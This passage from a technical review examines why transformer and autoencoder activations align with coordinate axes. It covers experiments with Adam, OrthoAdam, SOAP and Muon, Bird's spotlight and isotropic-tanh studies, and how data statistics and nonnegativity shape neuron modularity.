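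OrthoAdam doesn't always lower kurtosis by itself. With per-channel normalisation scales, kurtosis was 381 under RMSNorm and 188 under LayerNorm. This is consistent with the symmetry argument, because separate scales violate its condition on the loss. A model with single-scale RMSNorm, OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax scored 323, which is harder to explain. That score probably reflects mainly the first token, because a longer OrthoAdam run with ordinary softmax scored 446 on the first token and only 20 on the others. But in a 130-million-parameter Llama-style model with ordinary softmax, kurtosis was about the same under OrthoAdam (436 on the first token and 170 on the others) as under Adam (435 and 170).

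Ordinary softmax may explain why some activation vectors become very long, but not why they lie along coordinate axes. Rotating the stream and adjusting the matrices to match leaves the attention weights unchanged, so something else in these runs must depend on the axes.

The rotation may explain why some architectures stay aligned under OrthoAdam. A full $Q$ for a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix would have more than five trillion entries, so a practical version has to use a more restricted set of rotations, which may not treat all directions alike. Rounding could also be the cause. The main comparisons don't separate the two explanations, and until someone does, the claim that OrthoAdam removes alignment holds only for some architectures.

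### SOAP, Shampoo and the size of Adam's steps

He et al. tested rotations that the optimiser computes from the gradients. For a weight matrix with gradient $G$, Shampoo keeps running averages of $GG^\top$ and $G^\top G$. Let the columns of $U$ and $V$ be the eigenvectors of these two averages, respectively. SOAP, a related optimiser, rotates the gradient to $U^\top G V$, applies AdamW there, and rotates the resulting step back. One version of Shampoo amounts to doing the same with AdaFactor in place of AdamW.

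Unlike the axes in OrthoAdam, these axes turn with the network. If rotating the stream changes $G$ to $GQ$, it also changes $V$ to $Q^\top V$, so

$$U^\top (GQ)(Q^\top V) = U^\top G V.$$

AdamW then receives the same numbers as before. Apart from details such as the eigenvectors' signs, SOAP is equivariant even though it applies an axis-dependent optimiser internally.

He and colleagues compared AdamW with SOAP, and AdaFactor with its rotated version, in 130-million-parameter models trained on code. The normalisation layers had no trainable scales. In both pairs, the rotated optimiser produced much lower channel-RMS kurtosis. The pattern held across batch sizes and learning-rate schedules, which change how many steps the optimiser takes. SOAP also learned faster per step than AdamW, so the lower kurtosis didn't come from slower learning.

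They also measured channel-RMS kurtosis in 125-million-parameter models with LayerNorm, trained on books and Wikipedia. With AdamW and a peak learning rate of 0.001, the average kurtosis over layers was 61.4 and the perplexity was 15.40. With SOAP, these fell to 5.1 and 14.80. In a variant with gated attention, which lets heads switch off their output, the kurtosis fell less, from 28.8 to 16.7. Both designs keep LayerNorm's separate scale for each channel, so the kurtosis wouldn't necessarily fall all the way to the random baseline.

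In the same paper, different tokens had more similar activation vectors with SOAP and the Shampoo-like optimiser than with AdamW or AdaFactor. In terms of the matrix $C$ from the discussion of channel-RMS kurtosis, $\operatorname{Tr}(C^2)$ was larger relative to $(\operatorname{Tr} C)^2$, so the activations were more concentrated in a few directions. But nearly all of $\operatorname{Tr}(C^2)$, which is the sum of the squared entries of $C$, came from off-diagonal entries, and kurtosis depends only on the diagonal ones. Large directions shared across tokens therefore remained after the change of optimiser, but they no longer lined up with single coordinates.

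He and colleagues compared Adam with SGD on an easier task than language modelling, so that both would train at similar speeds. They trained a six-layer residual network of feed-forward blocks, 1,024 coordinates wide, to classify small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Both optimisers improved training accuracy at similar rates over the same 200 epochs (passes through the data), so the comparison did not require unequal schedules. For a given normalisation design, Adam always had higher channel-RMS kurtosis than SGD, with peaks around 40 in individual layers. With normalisation before each block, SGD's kurtosis fell during training.

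This is the best-matched comparison of SGD and Adam here, but its network is simpler and its outliers are much smaller than those of the language models. He et al. saw outliers in the residual stream only after whitening the images, which removes correlations between the input coordinates.

Lowering Adam's peak learning rate can also reduce outliers without slowing convergence. This happened in several 130-million-parameter designs when the rate was lowered from 0.001 to 0.0003, and at 1.2 billion parameters when it was lowered from 0.001 to 0.0006.

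Increasing $\epsilon$, the constant in Adam's denominator, reduces how much the optimiser rescales small gradients. For example, at the usual $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, parameters with steady gradients of 0.01 and 0.00001 both move at almost the full learning rate. At $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, the first still moves at 99% of the learning rate, but the second moves at only 9%. Raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-4}$ steadily lowered channel-RMS kurtosis in 130-million-parameter models, averaged over three seeds. Convergence speed didn't noticeably change for values below $3\times10^{-4}$.

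He et al. take this as evidence that adaptivity is crucial. The result is suggestive, but a larger $\epsilon$ also shrinks many of the steps, and smaller steps reduce outliers by themselves. The problem is more obvious at seven billion parameters, where raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ cut the peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10 but slowed learning considerably. In the 125-million-parameter LayerNorm model, the same increase only lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6. The rotated optimisers provide better evidence because they change the axes without a loss of speed.

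### Models trained with Muon

Muon is equivariant and trains language models quickly, so it should be an ideal replacement for Adam in these experiments.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization*, combine Muon with single-scale RMSNorm and a learnable projection that spreads out large values from the embeddings. The project's repository, *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025), lists 1.4-billion-parameter models that differ in these components. The standard Adam model has an excess kurtosis of 1,818.56. A model trained entirely with Muon, without the other two changes, has 361.35. The model with all three components has 0.04.

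Replacing Adam cut excess kurtosis by about 80%, but the remainder was still very large. This contradicts the claim that Adam is the only cause, but it is consistent with the symmetry argument because the Muon-only model lacks single-scale normalisation. The full recipe also changes the architecture, so we can't credit Muon with the whole drop to 0.04.

The repository's low-precision tests show how strong the remaining outliers are. When the developers quantized the models to 4 bits without any rotation, perplexity was about 80,000 for the Adam model and 800,000 for the Muon-only one, so both were useless. With a Hadamard rotation, a fixed rotation that takes little compute, the Muon-only model's perplexity fell to 24.8, while the Adam model's was still about 30,000.

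Other studies of Muon measure related properties. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) compares the activations of models pretrained with AdamW and Muon using

$$\frac{\|x\|_1}{\sqrt{d}\,\|x\|_2},$$

the square root of the Treves-Rolls score, so lower values mean greater sparsity. AdamW's activations were much sparser, especially those entering the layers. This fits with weaker alignment under Muon, though the difference could come from either a few huge coordinates or many inactive ones.

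Ruan and colleagues found that activations in Muon-trained models have a higher effective rank, meaning they spread more evenly over directions. Their experiments included GPT-2 models with 124 and 354 million parameters. Effective rank doesn't change under rotation, so it doesn't measure alignment, but it complicates the interpretation of channel-RMS kurtosis because the highest possible score, $d/\text{PR}$, tends to fall as activations spread out. A Muon-trained model could score lower partly because its dominant directions are weaker, even if they are just as closely aligned with the axes. Activations in He and colleagues' SOAP models became more concentrated instead, so equivariant optimisers don't all lower kurtosis in the same way.

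Switching to Muon after pretraining seems to do much less. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports the kurtosis of activation channels after fine-tuning with Adam or Muon for eight benchmarks. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four and slightly lower with Adam on two, and the other two differed by less than 0.1. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, so the condition on the starting weights may already fail. An equivariant optimiser does not itself favour the standard axes, but that does not mean it will remove an alignment that is already there.

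### What does it cost to rotate Adam?

Kaul and colleagues say that OrthoAdam doesn't harm performance. This seems to conflict with the 16% slowdown that Maes and colleagues measured when one rotation mixed all of GPT-2's parameters. Rotating each layer separately, which is closer to OrthoAdam, caused a smaller slowdown.

We roughly estimate that a 16% slowdown would raise the perplexity of Kaul and colleagues' models after 40,000 steps from 26.6 to about 26.9. With Adam and softmax-1, perplexity was 26.6 after 40,000 steps and 22.7 after 320,000. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so it fell by 0.159 over three doublings of the training length, or about 0.053 per doubling. Since 16% more steps is about 0.21 doublings, the slowdown would raise the loss by about 0.011.

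OrthoAdam's actual perplexity was 26.8, so a real slowdown of this size could look like no loss of performance in a comparison of final perplexities. The estimate is only approximate, because it combines different datasets and treats two separate learning-rate schedules as points on one curve. But it is enough to show that the two findings are compatible for small language models. It doesn't apply to the vision transformer, which slowed down far more.

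The same reasoning applies to the model with independent rotations. In matrices that read from the stream, the rotation mixes the weights leading into each neuron, the kind of mixing that Maes and colleagues found harmless. But in matrices that write to the stream, it mixes the weights leaving each neuron, which slowed Adam somewhat in their experiments. Elhage and colleagues might not have noticed a difference of around 0.01 in a loss of about 3.

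OrthoAdam also takes extra time per step. Using OrthoAdam and softmax-1 together slowed the 130-million-parameter model from 7.5 to 6.0 steps per second and raised memory use from 22.6 to 23.3 gigabytes. The slowdown was smaller at 350 million parameters, from 3.3 to 3.0 steps per second.

Some rotations speed Adam up. Maes and colleagues also rotated each layer's parameters using the singular vectors of its gradient, and updated this rotation every 200 steps. GPT-2 then trained faster than in the standard axes, which is consistent with SOAP's advantage over AdamW. The standard axes are better for Adam than random ones, but they aren't the best, and a model doesn't have to keep its outliers to train quickly.

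Random rotations change the direction of Adam's preferred axes, but they can also make Adam less adaptive. After training under a global rotation, Adam's estimates of squared gradient size varied less across parameters, so its step sizes also varied less. Part of OrthoAdam's effect could therefore come from reduced adaptivity. SOAP is a useful comparison because its axes speed up training and still reduce outliers.

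### How could Adam produce a few large coordinates?

These experiments show that Adam's axes matter, but they don't explain why a few coordinates become huge while most stay ordinary, even though Adam's first step tends to change all coordinates by the same amount.

Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights in their Adam-trained models were those connected to the outlier coordinates, such as the rows of the attention and feed-forward output matrices that write to them. The same coordinates were outliers for different input texts. Kaul and colleagues infer that Adam made relatively large updates to the weights connected to these coordinates, and suggest that the outliers are a meaningless by-product of the optimiser.

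Differences in how steady the gradients are could produce such updates. Under Adam, a weight with a steady gradient moves by about $10{,}000\alpha$ in 10,000 steps. If the gradient's sign is random, the steps mostly cancel and the weight typically ends up about $100\alpha$ from where it started. Two weights with equally large gradients could therefore end up very different in size. This could also happen under SGD, but SGD would still move a weight slowly if its gradient were steady but tiny. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require tracking the gradients of future outlier coordinates before they become large.

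Some evidence suggests that gradients themselves are uneven along the parameter axes. Maes and colleagues recorded the largest gradient coordinate over 1,000 batches in a trained GPT-2 model. It was 0.883 in the standard axes and 0.015 after a global rotation. In a model trained with Adam under a global rotation, the values were 0.220 and 0.009. Gradients were therefore concentrated on some parameters even when Adam had not used the standard axes. But these axes cover all the model's parameters, including those for neurons and vocabulary entries, so the results don't show that particular stream coordinates have unusual gradients.

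He and colleagues looked more closely at how training updates change channel-RMS kurtosis. Suppose a step changes the activations from $X$ to $X + \Delta$. For neuron $j$, let $a_j$ be the mean of $X^2$ over inputs, $b_j$ the mean of $X\Delta$, and $c_j$ the mean of $\Delta^2$. The neuron's mean square then becomes $a_j + 2b_j + c_j$, and its contribution to the fourth moment becomes

$$(a_j + 2b_j + c_j)^2 = a_j^2 + 4a_jb_j + (4b_j^2 + 2a_jc_j) + 4b_jc_j + c_j^2.$$

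The term $4a_jb_j$ is linear in the size of the update and can be positive or negative, while the terms in brackets are quadratic and can never be negative. He and colleagues added up each kind of term over training in 130-million-parameter models, with momentum turned off. In the standard design, the quadratic terms accounted for most of the growth in the fourth moment. Lowering the learning rate, increasing $\epsilon$ and using SOAP each reduced the quadratic terms, which may explain why these three different changes to the optimiser have similar effects.

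A growing fourth moment isn't enough to raise kurtosis, however, because the second moment grows too. For example, two neurons with mean squares of 9 and 1 have a channel-RMS kurtosis of 1.64. If an update adds 1 to both mean squares, the kurtosis falls to 1.44. If it adds 2 to the larger one only, the kurtosis rises to 1.69. To raise kurtosis, updates have to favour neurons that are already large, and the decomposition doesn't explain why Adam's updates would do so.

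The pattern also changed when He and colleagues turned momentum back on, with the linear term dominating in the standard design. They attribute this to momentum mixing the contributions of different steps. An example shows how this could happen. If an activation goes from 0 to 10 in one step, its square grows by 100, all from the quadratic term. If it gets there in ten steps of 1, the linear terms contribute 90 and the quadratic terms only 10. The split therefore depends partly on how training divides the same movement into steps, so it can't identify the cause by itself. He and colleagues describe the theory of how outliers emerge during training as an open question.

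## Does an elementwise nonlinearity align activations by itself?

Replacing Adam left some kurtosis unexplained, and elementwise nonlinearities such as ReLU and tanh also depend on the axes. They can't align the residual stream by themselves, but they may align the vectors they act on directly.

Most of the controlled evidence comes from small autoencoders, which compress an input into a short vector and then approximately reconstruct the input from that vector.

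### Tanh in two directions

Tanh squashes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. It turns $(2, 0)$ into $(0.96, 0)$. A vector of the same length along the diagonal, $(1.41, 1.41)$, becomes $(0.89, 0.89)$, which has length 1.26, so the vector along the axis shrinks more. Tanh also rotates vectors that lie between the axis and the diagonal. For example, it moves a vector of length 2 from 22.5 degrees off the axis to about 34 degrees, toward the diagonal.

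A measurement taken straight after the nonlinearity is therefore a poor test of what training does. If an untrained layer feeds independent standard Gaussians into tanh, the outputs have an uncentred token-wise kurtosis of about 1.6, and a random rotation raises it to about 3. ReLU shifts the kurtosis in the other direction, to 6 in the untrained layer discussed earlier.

Measuring the layer's values before the nonlinearity avoids this problem, as long as no other nonlinearity comes earlier in the network. With Gaussian initial weights, those values start with no preferred axes. If they become aligned during training, the nonlinearity must have influenced the weights through the gradients.

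### A rotating spotlight

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, introduced a visual test for alignment with any set of candidate directions. The analogy is a spotlight turning in a dusty room, where one counts the particles in the beam at each angle. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the candidate directions as unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_m$. These could be the standard axes or any others.
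2. Take two of them, $b_\alpha$ and $b_\beta$, which span a plane through the origin.
3. Point the spotlight along $b_\alpha$ and turn it through a full circle in this plane. If the two are perpendicular, its direction at angle $\theta$ is $s(\theta) = \cos\theta\, b_\alpha + \sin\theta\, b_\beta$.
4. Rescale every activation vector to unit length, and count those whose dot product with $s(\theta)$ is at least a threshold $\epsilon$.
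5. Divide by the total number of vectors, and repeat for all angles and all pairs.

The result for one pair is a curve,

$$f(\theta) = \frac{\#\{x : \hat{x}\cdot s(\theta) \ge \epsilon\}}{\#\{x\}},$$

where $\hat x$ is the rescaled activation vector. With $\epsilon = 0.9$, the beam is a cone reaching 26 degrees to every side, including out of the plane.

To interpret the curve, Bird applies the same procedure to the candidate directions, as if they were the activations. This reference curve peaks whenever the spotlight passes a candidate. If the network's curve peaks at the same angles, the activations are aligned with the candidates. If it peaks halfway between those angles, the activations are anti-aligned, meaning they systematically avoid the candidates. If it is flat, the activations favor no direction in that plane.

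Real activations are never uniformly distributed across directions, even before training, so a uniform distribution is not a useful baseline. In 24 dimensions, it would put only about five in ten billion activations inside a 26-degree cone, so we would expect the cone to be empty. The useful comparisons are with the untrained network and with randomly chosen candidates, which serve as a rotation control.

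The method works best in narrow layers. In the artificial outlier layer from the earlier comparison of measures, for example, the vectors have a typical length of 43.6 and an outlier coordinate of 30, so their dot product with the outlier axis is about 0.69 after rescaling. At $\epsilon = 0.9$ the spotlight would miss all of them, although token-wise kurtosis easily detects the outlier.

### Tilting the neurons

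Bird designed the experiments so that only the activation function could favour particular axes in the measured layer. The autoencoders learned to reconstruct handwritten digits from MNIST or images from CIFAR. Training used gradient descent with momentum, Gaussian starting weights, and no normalisation or regularisation. Bird chose reconstruction because a classifier's output layer assigns one coordinate to each class, which could also introduce preferred axes. In the small models, no activation function came before the measured layer.

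The activation function was a version of tanh that acts along chosen directions instead of the standard axes:

$$f(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \tanh\big(\max(0,\, z\cdot b_i)\big)\, b_i.$$

With $m = 2n$ directions in a layer of $n$ neurons, the $b_i$ form opposite pairs along $n$ perpendicular axes. The formula then gives ordinary tanh in a rotated set of axes. For other values of $m$, Bird added a correction so that the function still behaves like tanh along each chosen direction.

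The main example is a small MNIST autoencoder with 24 neurons and 48 directions. Before training, very few activation vectors fell within the beam at any angle. After training, the curves for unseen images had clear peaks that coincided with the reference peaks. In a network with 10 neurons and 20 directions, Bird compared three sets of candidate directions. The chosen directions gave strong peaks, random directions gave none, and the standard axes gave one small peak that did not line up with the reference.

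The average curves also indicate how strong the alignment was. The spotlight counts each of the 48 reference vectors only when it points near that vector, so the average reference peak is 1/48, or 2.1%. The activation peak, averaged over all planes and all four right angles, is the share of activation vectors within 26 degrees of a chosen direction, divided by 48. Bird reports that the two average curves closely match, which implies that nearly all the activation vectors lay within 26 degrees of a chosen direction.

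But the vectors weren't spread evenly over those directions. In some planes the peaks reached about 90% of the dataset, while in many others the curves stayed close to zero. Cones around perpendicular directions don't overlap at this width, so only one direction can hold 90% of the vectors. The example therefore resembles a layer with one dominant coordinate more than one in which different digits activate different neurons. Bird suggests the bias terms or a surplus of neurons might be responsible.

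The tilt is weaker evidence than it appears. If the columns of $B$ are the $n$ perpendicular axes, then $f(z) = B\tanh(B^\top z)$. Rewriting the network in terms of $B^\top z$ gives an ordinary tanh network, and training works the same way on both versions. So if ordinary tanh aligns activations with the standard axes, the tilted version must align them with the tilted axes. The tilt can still rule out a cause tied to the stored coordinates, such as rounding or an overlooked axis-dependent step in the software, because such a cause would have aligned activations with the standard axes whatever the activation function.

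### Activations that avoid the axes

In nearly all the networks with $m = 2n$, activations clustered around the chosen directions. A few showed no signal until Bird lowered $\epsilon$ to about 0.7, which widens the cone to about 46 degrees, so their clusters were much more diffuse. Bird suspects that these networks hadn't finished training.

Other sets of directions gave less consistent results. When the function used $n + 1$ evenly spaced directions, the activations were anti-aligned in all the small models tested but aligned in the large ones. With many more directions than neurons, the outcome varied. A large MNIST model with 10 neurons and 40 directions was aligned, while one with 24 neurons and 96 directions was diffusely anti-aligned. The large models are harder to interpret because they do have an activation function before the measured layer, and some of the structure may come from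 that function despite the linear map in between.

Bird speculates that anti-alignment may occur because it lets a network represent more things, though with more interference between them. A layer with 10 neurons has only 20 directions along its axes, counting both signs, but 1,024 diagonals on which all coordinates have equal magnitude. Bird notes that this idea does little to explain the results with many directions.

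Anti-aligned layers would look very different from aligned ones on the usual measures, since a vector exactly on a diagonal has an uncentred token-wise kurtosis of only 1. An elementwise nonlinearity can therefore make a layer's axes special without producing any outlier dimensions.

The spotlight can also miss this kind of structure. In 24 dimensions, a full diagonal makes an angle of about 73 degrees with the nearest direction in any plane spanned by two axes. A layer whose vectors all lay on such diagonals would therefore give flat, empty curves at $\epsilon = 0.9$, just like an unaligned layer. Token-wise kurtosis would distinguish the two, because it would be 1 for the diagonal layer and about 2.8 for the unaligned one.

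### Ordinary tanh against isotropic tanh

Tilting the function moves its preferred axes but doesn't remove them. In a follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025), the comparison is with a function that has no preferred axes at all. The two functions are

$$f_{\text{ordinary}}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tanh(z\cdot e_i)\, e_i, \qquad f_{\text{isotropic}}(z) = \tanh(\|z\|)\,\frac{z}{\|z\|},$$

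where $e_i$ is the $i$-th standard axis. They agree for any vector along an axis. Elsewhere, ordinary tanh squashes each coordinate separately, while isotropic tanh shortens the whole vector and keeps its direction.

Bird replaced the spotlight with a projection method that also shows the lengths of the vectors. For each pair of standard axes, the method projects each activation vector $v$ onto their plane to get $v_\parallel$. It keeps $v$ only if $\|v_\parallel\|/\|v\|$ exceeds 0.75, meaning that $v$ lies within about 41 degrees of the plane. It then plots the two coordinates of $v_\parallel$ and overlays the plots for all pairs. Alignment appears as horizontal and vertical beams, and anti-alignment as diagonal ones.

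The main comparison used ten autoencoders trained on CIFAR images, five with ordinary tanh and five with isotropic tanh, with all else the same. Each had an 18-neuron layer with no activation function before it. Over 125 epochs, the activations in the ordinary tanh networks formed narrow beams, mostly horizontal, vertical or diagonal, while those in the isotropic tanh networks stayed in broad, roughly round clouds.

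In the ordinary networks, the number of plotted points rose from about 2,000 early in training to about 200,000, while it stayed near 2,000 in the isotropic ones. Bird concludes that the great majority of activations had joined the aligned structure, but the count doesn't establish this, because each point is a projection and one image can produce several. A vector close to one axis passes the test in all 17 planes that contain that axis, and no vector can pass in more. The 200,000 points must therefore come from at least about 12,000 different images, which is only between a fifth and a quarter of the training set. The hundredfold increase is still hard to explain without alignment.

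Repeated projection also creates artefacts. When Bird applied the method to Gaussian samples and randomly chosen axes, faint clusters still appeared along the axes of the plots, because chance concentrations there are counted many times. Pixel values between 0 and 1 cause another artefact. They give all images a large positive average in common, which random starting weights send in one direction, often producing a diagonal cluster before any training. Standardising each pixel reduced this problem. Ordinary tanh then still produced clusters related to the axes, but they were more diffuse.

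The isotropic networks show no alignment, as the symmetry argument predicts. With isotropic tanh throughout, all three conditions hold for the hidden layer, so no axis can be favoured across repeated runs except by chance. This result is a useful check on the software and the plots. The ordinary networks provide the new information, because the symmetry argument does not determine whether their activations align.

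The argument allows activations in isotropic networks to form clusters instead of varying smoothly, because clusters survive any rotation and can form when the images themselves fall into groups. In deeper isotropic networks, Bird found clusters, mostly at angles unrelated to the axes. The broader claim that elementwise functions make activations more discrete therefore depends on the plots alone, and the functions compared there also differ in output scale. With 18 neurons, ordinary tanh can output vectors up to 4.2 long, while isotropic tanh can't exceed a length of 1. This difference could affect how tightly activations cluster, but it can't explain why the clusters tend to lie near the axes.

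### Leaky ReLU prefers a diagonal

The same paper repeats the comparison with leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small factor, here 0.01. Unlike tanh, leaky ReLU doesn't level off for large inputs, so the comparison helps show whether leveling off caused the alignment. The isotropic version changes only a vector's length.

Ordinary leaky ReLU also produced narrow beams in the layer before the first activation function, but they usually lay along a single diagonal and rarely along the axes. Bird relates this diagonal to the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Leaky ReLU treats that direction differently from the other diagonals because it scales positive and negative numbers differently. Flipping the sign of tanh's input only flips the sign of its output, so all diagonals are equivalent for tanh.

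Bird then built two versions of leaky ReLU that, like tanh, treat positive and negative inputs alike, and these mostly produced beams along the axes. This supports the idea that a function's symmetries influence the pattern, although some plots were faint and the variants differ from leaky ReLU in other ways.

Leaky ReLU tends to align activations with a diagonal, so an elementwise function won't necessarily produce outlier dimensions. This matters for current language models because their activation functions are much closer to leaky ReLU than to tanh. If most activations lie along the direction with equal coordinates, uncentred kurtosis falls towards 1, while centred kurtosis is unaffected by the component along that direction.

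### How a later function affects an earlier layer

The measured layers come before the activation function, so the function can influence them only through training. Consider a layer $z = Wx + b$ followed by $f(z)$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $f(z)$. Bird calculates how one step of gradient descent on $W$ and $b$ changes $z$ for the same input:

$$\Delta z = -\eta\,(\|x\|^2 + 1)\, J^\top g,$$

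where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ at $z$. For ordinary tanh, $J$ is diagonal with entries $1 - \tanh^2(z_i)$, so it rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately. For isotropic tanh, with $r = \|z\|$ and $\hat z = z/r$,

$$J = \frac{\tanh r}{r}\, I + \left(1 - \tanh^2 r - \frac{\tanh r}{r}\right)\hat z \hat z^\top.$$

This matrix scales the part of the gradient along $z$ by one factor and the part perpendicular to $z$ by another. Both factors depend only on the length of $z$. The table shows what remains of a gradient of length 1 when $z$ has two coordinates and length 2.

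| Function and position of $z$ | Gradient along $z$ | Gradient perpendicular to $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tanh, on an axis | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary tanh, on a diagonal | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Isotropic tanh, any direction | 0.07 | 0.48 |

Both functions distort the gradient, but only ordinary tanh distorts it differently on an axis and on a diagonal. It makes a vector on an axis harder to lengthen than to turn, while a vector on a diagonal is equally easy to lengthen and to turn.

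Bird suggests that such differences could draw activations into certain regions over many steps. The calculation covers one step for one input and holds the earlier layers fixed. It shows how the updates depend on the axes, but it doesn't predict whether clusters will form on the axes or on the diagonals, because that also depends on the gradients $g$, which come from the task.

### Does the alignment harm reconstruction?

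An autoencoder should preserve information, so Bird also compared reconstruction errors on unseen images, with five runs per configuration. On standardised CIFAR images, isotropic tanh had a lower error than ordinary tanh at every width and depth tested. The same was true on standardised MNIST, except in the deepest and widest network, where ordinary tanh was slightly better. Isotropic leaky ReLU had a lower error than ordinary leaky ReLU in every case.

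The results for tanh were mixed when the pixels weren't standardised. In one CIFAR network with 32 neurons, ordinary tanh on unstandardised images had the lowest error of the four combinations. Bird describes the results as preliminary, and all the networks used a learning rate of 0.08, which may suit one function better than the other. The functions also differ in scale and in how they treat a vector's length, so a lower error doesn't show that alignment caused the loss of information.

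### Networks without individual neurons

Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, generalises isotropic tanh to

$$f(z) = \sigma(\|z\|)\,\frac{z}{\|z\|},$$

where $\sigma$ is any nonlinear function of one number. With such a function, one can rotate a hidden layer and compensate in the neighbouring weights, as with the residual stream. In one experiment, Bird used this freedom to rewrite a 100-neuron layer of a trained image classifier so that each neuron received input from only one neuron in the layer before. The network's outputs changed by less than 0.001% on average, which is consistent with rounding error.

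Individual neurons in these networks therefore have no special role in the computation, so measuring alignment requires particular care. Rotating a trained layer onto the directions in which its activations vary most might raise its kurtosis a lot, but the higher score would reflect the choice of axes, not anything that happened during training.

### From autoencoders to language models

In a small autoencoder, an elementwise nonlinearity can align the layer before it without help from Adam, normalisation or an earlier nonlinearity. The design supports this claim well because so little else in it depends on the axes. The evidence is much weaker on how often this happens and how large the effect is. The follow-up's measured layers had at most 32 neurons, and most of its conclusions depend on judging the shapes in plots. Bird acknowledges that suitable statistical measures would strengthen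 these conclusions. Token-wise kurtosis with a rotation control would be easy to add and would make the results comparable with those for language models.

These experiments also come from a single author, and work by others addresses the question less directly. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) starts from a network of two linear layers, in which no neuron has a fixed role. It concludes that the basis matters for networks in general, but that they don't need one particular basis to reach the same accuracy. This is compatible with Bird's findings, but it concerns accuracy in different bases rather than the directions of activations.

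Bird only speculates about transformers, and proposes studying their components one at a time. The closest equivalent of the measured layer is the vector $W_{\text{in}}x$ inside a feed-forward layer, just before the nonlinearity. In language models, this vector usually has thousands of coordinates, and Adam can favour the same axes as the nonlinearity does. To test the nonlinearity's effect directly, one could train two matched models with an equivariant optimiser, one with an elementwise function and one with an isotropic function, and compare the kurtosis of $W_{\text{in}}x$ in each with that of a rotated copy.

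## What can the statistics of the data contribute?

Training data could contribute to basis alignment in two ways. First, the data could contain sparse or heavy-tailed factors, which raise kurtosis if the network represents each factor on its own coordinate. For example, a text's language might be a sparse factor if a few documents are in French and the rest are in English. Second, the data could influence which axes the network favours.

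If the starting weights, loss and optimiser treat all rotated bases of a residual stream alike, the symmetry argument shows that the data can't favour any axis. But once something else has made the axes special, the data affect how strongly the activations align with them.

### Why mixed sources look Gaussian

Suppose the data come from independent factors, or sources, $s_1, \dots, s_k$, each with mean 0, variance 1 and excess kurtosis $\kappa$. Kurtosis here describes one variable over many inputs, not the coordinates of one token. A neuron computes the mixture $y = \sum_i w_i s_i$, with weights scaled so that $\sum_i w_i^2 = 1$. Expanding $y^4$ and averaging gives

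$$\mathbb{E}[y^4] = 3 + \kappa \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i^4,$$

so the neuron's excess kurtosis is $\kappa\sum_i w_i^4$. A neuron that carries one source keeps the full $\kappa$, and one that mixes $k$ sources equally has only $\kappa/k$.

Sources that are zero on 95% of inputs and Gaussian on the rest have an excess kurtosis of 57. Mixing two of them equally lowers it to 28.5, and mixing 100 lowers it to 0.57. After a random rotation of 1,000 such sources, the average neuron has an excess kurtosis of about 0.17. Independent component analysis, a family of methods for recovering sources from mixtures, often searches for the directions in which the data look least Gaussian.

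Alignment with Gaussian sources remains undetectable. For uniformly distributed sources, $\kappa = -1.2$, so mixing raises a neuron's kurtosis from 1.8 towards 3.

Sparse sources can explain a layer with many selective neurons, but they poorly explain an outlier dimension that is large on most tokens. The data could explain such a dimension only if most tokens shared a component.

### Data with axes of their own

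Some data come with meaningful coordinates. An image is a list of pixel values, and classifiers usually learn from one-hot labels, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. A classifier's final output has one coordinate per class, so any optimiser that trains the classifier successfully will align this output with the class axes. Similarly, a residual network that added its layers' outputs directly to the raw pixels would have a residual stream whose axes correspond to pixels.

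A learned linear map in between removes this advantage. The input to a language model is in effect a one-hot vector over the vocabulary. With 50,000 entries, its uncentred token-wise kurtosis is 50,000. But the embedding matrix replaces this vector with perhaps 768 learned numbers, and if these are initialised as independent Gaussians, their kurtosis starts at about 3.

### When do neurons separate the sources?

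With an elementwise constraint on the neurons, the data can determine whether each neuron carries one source or a mixture. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, study a linear autoencoder whose neurons, like biological firing rates, can't be negative:

$$z = W_{\text{in}}s + b_{\text{in}}, \qquad s = W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad z \ge 0.$$

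The optimal solution reconstructs the sources perfectly with the least energy, which is the average of $\|z\|^2$ plus $\lambda$ times the squared weights. Rotating the activations doesn't change this energy, so only the condition $z \ge 0$ distinguishes the neurons' axes from other directions.

A mixed neuron that computes $s_1 + s_2 + b$ needs a bias $b$ large enough to keep it from going negative, and a larger bias uses more energy. Two separate neurons could instead compute $s_1 + b_1$ and $s_2 + b_2$. If the sources $s_1$ and $s_2$ are uncorrelated and have mean 0, the mixed neuron uses less energy than the two separate neurons when $b^2 < b_1^2 + b_2^2$. Which option uses less energy can differ even between two very simple datasets, each with four equally common inputs.

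| Inputs $(s_1, s_2)$ | Lowest $s_1 + s_2$ | Mixed, $b^2$ | Separate, $b_1^2 + b_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | −1 | 1 | 2 |

In the first dataset, both sources can reach their lowest values together, so a neuron that mixes them needs a large bias, and separate neurons are more efficient. Mixing is more efficient in the second dataset, where the sources never reach their lowest values together. The second dataset forms a plus sign along the source axes, so a network that mixes its sources loses an alignment present in the data.

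For any number of sources, let $\bar s_j$ be source $j$ minus its mean, with its sign chosen so that its lowest value is no farther from zero than its highest. Dorrell and colleagues prove that the best solution gives each neuron at most one source if and only if every mixture $w$ of two or more sources satisfies

$$\big(\min w^\top \bar s\big)^2 + \sum_{j \ne k} w_j w_k \langle \bar s_j \bar s_k\rangle > \sum_j \big(w_j \min \bar s_j\big)^2,$$

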